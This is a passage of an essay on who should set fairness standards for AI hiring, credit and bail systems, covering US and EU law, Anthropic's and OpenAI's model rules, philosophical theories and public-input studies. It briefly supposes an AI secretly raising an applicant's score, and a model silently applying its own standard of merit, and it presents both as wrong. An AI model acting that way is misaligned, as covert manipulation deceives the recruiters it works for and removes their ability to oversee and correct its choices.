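### States and cities

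State and city rules fill some of the gap. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year, publish the selection rates for each sex and racial group, and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants meets the audit rule by publishing the figures, though someone might then use them in a federal lawsuit. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches.

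Other states regulate results more directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. Under Californian regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether a firm tested its system for bias. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. These rules may face a federal challenge, because Trump's April 2025 order directs the Attorney General to look for grounds to override state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

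### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between *direct* discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and *indirect* discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. But it differs from US law in three ways that matter for decision systems:

- Direct discrimination does not require intent. A system that marks women down for being women breaks the law even if its makers tried to prevent this.
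- An employer can justify indirect discrimination only if its rule is an appropriate and *necessary* means to a legitimate aim. The insurance firm could test applicants on handling claims, so it would struggle to show that it needs to reject everyone with a career gap.
- Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. This helps people who cannot see inside the software, though they still need some facts to start with.

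The EU's necessity test gives more weight to disadvantaged groups than the US test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that bias-preserving measures fit EU law poorly. EU discrimination law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but not by age, because its protection against age discrimination applies only to work.

In 2023 the EU's highest court also ruled on a vendor that claimed only to give advice, a German credit agency. It held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily. Like Lin, the court considered the score's effect in practice rather than who formally rejected the applicant.

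The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes most systems for recruiting staff or judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical records, and check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct these biases. Without such data, they would face the problem St George's had when nobody recorded applicants' race. Employers and lenders must tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

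These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit. Until then, applicants rely mainly on discrimination and data-protection law. The Act's outright bans took effect earlier. Since February 2025, the Act has barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act is much more specific about procedure than about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. It relies partly on human overseers, and developers must help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can enforce this duty. To prove that a recruiter trusted the system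 too much, someone would need to know what an unbiased recruiter would have decided, which is often impossible to establish. The duty also falls on the developer, although the employer controls other possible causes of the bias, such as how staff work.

### Demands without priorities

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, think this vagueness is a general fault of AI regulation. They imagine a state court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants will be dangerous if released before trial:

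- Option A is fairly accurate, but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants.
- Option B makes errors evenly across race and sex, but makes slightly more of them in every group.
- Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B, but needs more sensitive personal data.

Under official guidance, courts should value accuracy, equality and privacy, but the guidance doesn't specify which to give up when they conflict. Bambauer and Zarsky call this failure to set priorities abdication. They note that the AI Act requires privacy, accuracy, consistency, comprehensibility and protection against bias without ranking them or setting minimum levels. Whichever tool a court picks, a critic can therefore attack it for lacking one of these qualities.

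Bambauer and Zarsky's main example of such criticism comes from a 2022 White House blueprint for AI rights, which cited a lender whose system charged graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance student loans. The example came from a test of three invented borrowers who differed only in whether they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky reply that degrees from these institutions differ in market value. They ask whether the system would still be considered biased if it charged graduates of a similar but mostly white university the same price as Howard graduates. The blueprint does not answer this. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that some criticism is justified, as with the hospital software that used cost as a proxy for illness, because better targets were available that would have done little harm to other kinds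 of fairness.

They propose that developers make these trade-offs deliberately and that a well-considered choice should count as "fair enough" where the law sets no clear priority. That would protect careful developers from being condemned in hindsight. But it would also let a developer choose Option A after careful thought, and that care doesn't help a harmless defendant who stays in jail because of an inflated score.

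The charge of abdication fits the AI Act better than discrimination law, which sets some priorities. In both the US and the EU, an employer can defend a neutral test that disadvantages one group if the test is good enough, but it can rarely defend rejecting people for their race. Trump's order sets a clearer priority by putting equal treatment ahead of equal results. Neither discrimination law nor the order specifies whether a developer should prefer calibration or error-rate balance.

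### What AI companies ask of their models

Employers increasingly use general-purpose language models to read applications, so the developers' rules matter too. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It lists fairness, justice and equality among the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm, along with others such as privacy, autonomy and the rule of law. The list is in no particular order, so Bambauer and Zarsky could make the same complaint about it. Anthropic deliberately relies on judgement instead of a formula to weigh the values.

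The constitution is firmer about unlawful discrimination. A business that builds a product on Claude cannot direct it to discriminate illegally against the product's users based on protected traits. But when a recruiter gives Claude CVs, the recruiter is the user, so this rule doesn't protect Ruth. She has to depend on Claude's more general duty to care about people its work affects.

On contested political and moral questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different views. By default, Claude should present the main positions fairly and keep its own opinions to itself, but it should not pretend that evidence is balanced when it is not. Claude would presumably withhold its opinion on whether affirmative action is just, but not its answer on whether employers respond to names on CVs, because researchers have measured that.

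Anthropic also allows Claude to disagree with it, and does not want its own moral mistakes to limit Claude's ethics. Claude may reach unconventional conclusions when reasoning about ethics, but it should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour. It may object or refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic, but it may not deceive people or undermine human oversight. If Claude thought the insurance firm's rule on career gaps was unfair, it could tell the recruiter so or decline to apply the rule, but secretly raising Ruth's score would be dishonest.

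In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not on the list, though unfair treatment could count as a harm. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. Where instructions don't cover a case, its models use judgement within OpenAI's firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. An employer's idea of merit would therefore usually count for more than the model's own, unless following it would cross a boundary or cause serious harm.

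| Who sets the standard | Ideal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress and courts (Title VII) | Selection on qualifications; criteria that exclude a protected group must be job-related | Private lawsuits; the EEOC, which is withdrawing its guidelines on selection |
| President Trump (April 2025 order) | Equal treatment of individuals, without a duty to justify unequal results | Agencies drop cases and repeal rules |
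| President Trump (July 2025 order) | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality in models the government buys | Federal contracts |
| New York City | Openness about selection rates | Yearly audits and daily fines, weakly enforced |
| Illinois, California and Connecticut | No discrimination through software, even if unintended in Illinois and California | State agencies and lawsuits |
| EU discrimination law | No direct discrimination; rules that disadvantage a group must be necessary | National courts, with a shifted burden of proof |
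| EU AI Act | Careful design, checks for bias and human oversight | Regulators and fines, from December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| Anthropic (constitution) | Fairness as one value among many; even-handedness on contested questions | Training; Claude may object or refuse |
| OpenAI (Model Spec) | Faithfulness to what people intend, within set boundaries | Training and OpenAI's own oversight |

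## Who ought to choose the ideals?

The case for improving on human judgement began with evidence that people judge one another badly, but people also write the laws and the company documents. If recruiters and judges are too biased to copy, it is not obvious why anyone should trust legislators, engineers or the public to define a better standard.

The main reply is that people can endorse a principle on reflection and still fail to follow it. A manager who calls back fewer applicants with Black names would probably agree that names should make no difference. The federal judges in the war-crimes appeal left sympathy out of their written reasons, which suggests they did not think they could defend relying on it. Choosing a standard also differs from judging a case. When someone writes a rule to count test marks and ignore surnames, they have no applicant in front of them to like or dislike,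 and other people can object to the rule before anyone applies it.

This works when someone has lapsed from a principle they already hold, but less well when the principle itself is prejudiced. Reflection may not reveal the prejudice, as when a senior committee at St George's reviewed Franglen's program and saw nothing wrong with it.

Unprejudiced people can also hold different principles. Suppose the insurance firm has two finalists, Ruth, who scored 80 on its practical test, and Owen, who scored 84. Owen's parents paid for a full-time course, while Ruth studied in the evenings. Two managers read the files without names, agree on every fact and take a month to think. One picks Owen because he handles claims slightly better, and the other picks Ruth because she got nearly as far with much less help. Each can state a rule and apply it to everyone. More thought might change one manager's mind,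 but neither has made a mistake that more thought would be bound to expose.

### An idealised judge

Philosophers have long asked what a judge much better than any human would say. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposed, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake and is always consistent.

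Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, suggest that AI could play part of this role. Their advisor would be impartial, well informed and consistent, but it would start from the user's own principles instead of a single true morality. A manager who says that only ability counts might learn from it that she had marked down three people for career gaps despite their excellent test results. This would correct her lapse but would not reconcile the two managers, because consistent advice would lead one to Owen and the other to Ruth.

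In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act only where people would agree under those conditions. They might well agree that employers should ignore names. If they still disagreed over Owen and Ruth, the AI would have no instruction to follow, and the firm would still need to fill the job.

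Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption behind such schemes, that rational people would converge on one morality given enough time and information. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they treat lasting disagreement as normal. They argue that societies hold together by accommodating moral differences without eliminating them. They conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to the setting and the community, with authority spread among many bodies.

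Nobody has reflected under ideal conditions, so nobody can prove that people's views would fail to converge if they did. But a developer who wants to build on that convergence has to work out now what people would agree on, and the only evidence is what imperfect people think. The quilt also has a weakness, because a community's norm may itself be the prejudice at issue. If every employer in a town distrusts people who have been carers, a system that follows local norms will reject Ruth.

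### A fair procedure

People who disagree about the answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) takes such a procedure from John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be Ruth, Owen or a customer with a burst pipe cannot tailor the rules to suit themselves.

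Rawls applied the resulting principles to the *basic structure* of society, the major institutions that together set people's rights and distribute advantages. Gabriel argues that AI systems now help form this structure when they influence who gets bail, credit, welfare or a job. Such systems can profoundly affect a person's prospects, and their decisions can add up over time to inequality that threatens people's standing as equals.

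The owner of an AI decision system must therefore be able to justify it to people with very different moral views, and cannot rely on private goals to do so. Developers should test the system before release and explain its performance in plain language. Justice requires fair equality of opportunity as well as equal treatment at the moment of decision, and any inequality the system helps to produce must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

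This last requirement, which Rawls called the *difference principle*, is stricter than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lending system can take one of two forms:

| | Income of the worst-off | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 30 |
| Design A | 11 | 45 |
| Design B | 14 | 38 |

Both designs improve on today, but only B satisfies the principle, because A leaves the worst-off with less than they could have. One could adopt A and tax the winners, but Gabriel argues that redistribution afterwards misses chances to prevent inequality, and that payments may not restore the self-respect people lose.

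The strongest objection is that people behind the veil might choose something else. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise the average, since each of them has an equal chance of being anyone, and that would favour A. A meritocrat such as Mulligan could add that someone who believes hard work deserves reward can still believe it after forgetting whether she works hard. The veil is hypothetical, so a philosopher or a developer has to imagine what people behind it would say. Gabriel also accepts that treating individuals consistently may conflict with securing similar outcomes for groups. The veil works well for excluding rules that people favour out of self-interest, but the two managers already have no personal stake in the outcome.

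### Asking the public

A more direct approach is to ask people. The best-known attempt is an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who already knew something about generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic statements.

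The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The score of each statement was the share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 83 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would pass.

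The researchers turned the surviving statements into 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial". They then trained one model on these and another on Anthropic's principles, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. This is encouraging, though the test covered answers to questions, not the selection of applicants.

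The statements that the filter removed matter more for merit. The researchers had started the voting with some statements of their own, including that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should correct historical injustices in its decisions. Neither appears among the 75 principles. A participant's proposal that developers should not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion won little support and is also absent. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good first and the other personal responsibility, failed because the groups disagreed about them. The public's constitution therefore requires fairness and equal treatment without choosing between the managers' ideas of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

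A later experiment suggests why agreement comes so easily at this level. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents debated AI policy on behalf of simulated people. In 1,000 debates about the wording of a policy, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point. They kept disagreeing only when the researchers had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. Hiring resembles the budget task because Owen and Ruth can't both have the job.

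*Collective Constitutional AI* also faces the objection that it is a kind of majority rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles favoured by most participants would govern everyone, including users who disagreed. The scoring rule protects the smaller of two large groups but does little for a minority within either. If 50 people in the larger group of about 700 all rejected a statement, its score would fall by only about seven per cent.

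AI delegates could let more people take part more often, but they bring a new inequality. In 5,947 simulated budget debates, Anthis and colleagues found that people got more of what they wanted if they told their delegates to write at length, cooperate less or demand specific figures. The choice of AI model also affected the results. When 746 real people tried the process, most preferred to speak for themselves, although they rated being represented by a delegate as fairer than giving their views to one AI that made the decision.

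None of these exercises singled out the people whom a particular system judges. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people with no training in AI, most of whom had borrowed money before, each spent about 95 minutes on a model that rated applicants for credit. They first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. Then, with a researcher's help, they used a purpose-built tool to turn this into something it could measure.

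One participant's criterion measured how many good risks the model recognised among foreign workers who had been late with past payments. This is a true positive rate for a group that few auditors would think to examine. Participants could also set rules about the process, such as giving gender no weight. The researchers showed them eight standard measures before they built their own, which may have influenced their choices, and 18 people recruited through a university can't represent borrowers in general. Still, the study shows that people without technical training can explain specifically what they mean by fairness if someone gives them time and tools.

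### What surveys can settle

Surveys reach far more people, but with simpler questions. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70 and 40 per cent, the proportional split gives them about $31,800 and $18,200.

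This is Aristotle's formula, and people liked it. In the first study, 200 participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for every pair of rates, and fairer than giving everything to the better applicant unless the rates were very far apart. (For a job, the nearest equivalent would be the weighted lottery of Singh and colleagues.)

In a second study of 1,800 people, the researchers also told participants each applicant's race. For the applicants with rates of 70 and 40 per cent, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only when the better applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues take this as support for affirmative action, but it is bias by the standard that race should make no difference. The survey results cannot establish which description is right.

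Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) addressed this dispute in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They recruited 1,193 US residents online, of whom 598 read about an algorithm that recommends applicants for interview and 595 about one that recommends defendants for bail. They randomly assigned each person one of four descriptions of the algorithm. In the "fair" version, it treated similar people alike whatever their group. In the "affirmative" version, it favoured people from historically marginalised groups over others with similar records, and in the "discriminatory" version it favoured those from historically privileged groups. A control version did not specify how the algorithm treated groups. Beforehand, a third of participants read about past discrimination and rated how fair such decisions are in their country, a third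 only gave the rating, and a third did neither.

Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. The average gaps were:

| Comparison | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fair above affirmative | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Fair above discriminatory | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Affirmative above discriminatory | 0.90 | 0.25 (may be due to chance) |

Participants of all political views rated the fair algorithm well. For hiring decisions, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, while the most conservative thought it about as unfair as the discriminatory one. For bail decisions, race mattered more than politics, and non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm fairer than white participants did. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals rated affirmative hiring algorithms as positively as fair ones, but their statistics imply that even the most liberal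 participants rated the affirmative ones more than a point lower on fairness.

Reading about past discrimination did not reliably change any of these ratings. More liberal participants also named more groups as marginalised, so some of the disagreement may be about which groups have suffered rather than what to do for them.

The agreement on equal treatment is real but narrower than it seems. The descriptions compared people with "similar qualifications", which presupposes an answer to what counts as a qualification, and the two managers disagree about that.

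Opinion data can show whether people would accept a standard, expose a false claim that everyone agrees, and reveal considerations that experts have missed. But it can't show that a standard is right, because the majority may share a prejudice. When Gallup asked Americans in 1936 whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her, 82 per cent said no. Requiring support from every opinion group would not filter out a prejudice that all the groups share. The views of the people harmed by that prejudice may also be hard to detect, since a sample that mirrors the population contains few members of any small minority. In the first loan study, about 16 of the 200 participants were Black.

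A developer can still learn from a prejudiced majority by asking for reasons as well as votes. If someone opposes hiring people with career gaps because they believe such employees make more mistakes, the firm can test that claim by checking those employees' work. If the reason is instead that carers belong at home, the firm could not defend it to Ruth.

### Experts who must answer for their choices

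In practice, as Luo and colleagues note, specialists and regulators usually choose the measures of fairness. There is a good case for this. Few members of the public know that calibration and error-rate balance can conflict, and a vote for both would give developers an instruction they couldn't follow. Specialists can work out the effects of each measure before anyone commits to one. They can also publish a rule, give reasons for it and change it when it fails.

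OpenAI defends its own rules partly by pointing to public input. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a public document gives people something concrete to question and improve, and describes a process for revising it. *Collective alignment* (2025) accepts that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they disagreed.

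The problem is that the company wrote the rules, ran the survey and decided which objections to accept. Experts may share a blind spot, as the committee at St George's did, or an interest in keeping the standard easy to meet. Publishing the rules lets outsiders find faults but gives them no power to correct them. At St George's, that power came from outside, when two doctors took the case to a commission that could investigate. Letting experts choose the ideals is acceptable only if somebody independent can demand their records and reasons and force a change.

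### One employer or millions of users

A chooser needs more of this when the choice binds more people. Rawls left people largely free to pursue their own aims outside society's basic structure. The insurance firm can reasonably prefer Owen's slightly better work, and another firm can prefer Ruth's potential, so long as both firms respect the law and applicants can apply elsewhere.

For a single employer, then, the institutional answer fits best, because the managers know what the job involves. They should state what they count as merit, keep records and let applicants and staff challenge the criteria. They could also hold sessions like those of Luo and colleagues with recent applicants, including some they rejected. An advisor of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu describe could also help by showing the managers where their choices depart from their own stated rule, and it doesn't require universal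 agreement.

The developer of a model that reads CVs for thousands of firms, by contrast, doesn't know the jobs. If it sided with one of the two managers, it would settle their dispute for all those firms at once and could make today's answer hard to change. Gabriel cites Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, who argues that when a technology's impact is great enough, this alone entitles citizens to be consulted. The developer should therefore build in only a small set of standards, such as ignoring names, that it can justify to people who disagree about much else, and leave the contested parts of merit to employers and legislatures. Public participation is a good way to choose these standards if the organisers recruit in many countries and include extra people from the groups most likely to lose, though a minority's protection against discrimination should not depend on winning the vote.

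Even a developer who would rather leave the choice of ideals to others can't avoid it entirely. When a recruiter types "pick the best five" without saying what "best" means, the model has to use some standard. It could ask what the job requires, or say which standard it applied, so that the managers realise there is a choice to make. If it applies its own standard without saying so, every firm that doesn't think to object will end up using the developer's guess about merit.

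Courts should be treated like the widely used model, even if they handle few cases, because a defendant can't move the case to a court with a better rule. Elected legislators should decide how to weigh a harmless person's time in jail against the risk of a crime, after specialists have explained the drawbacks of each choice and whom it would affect.
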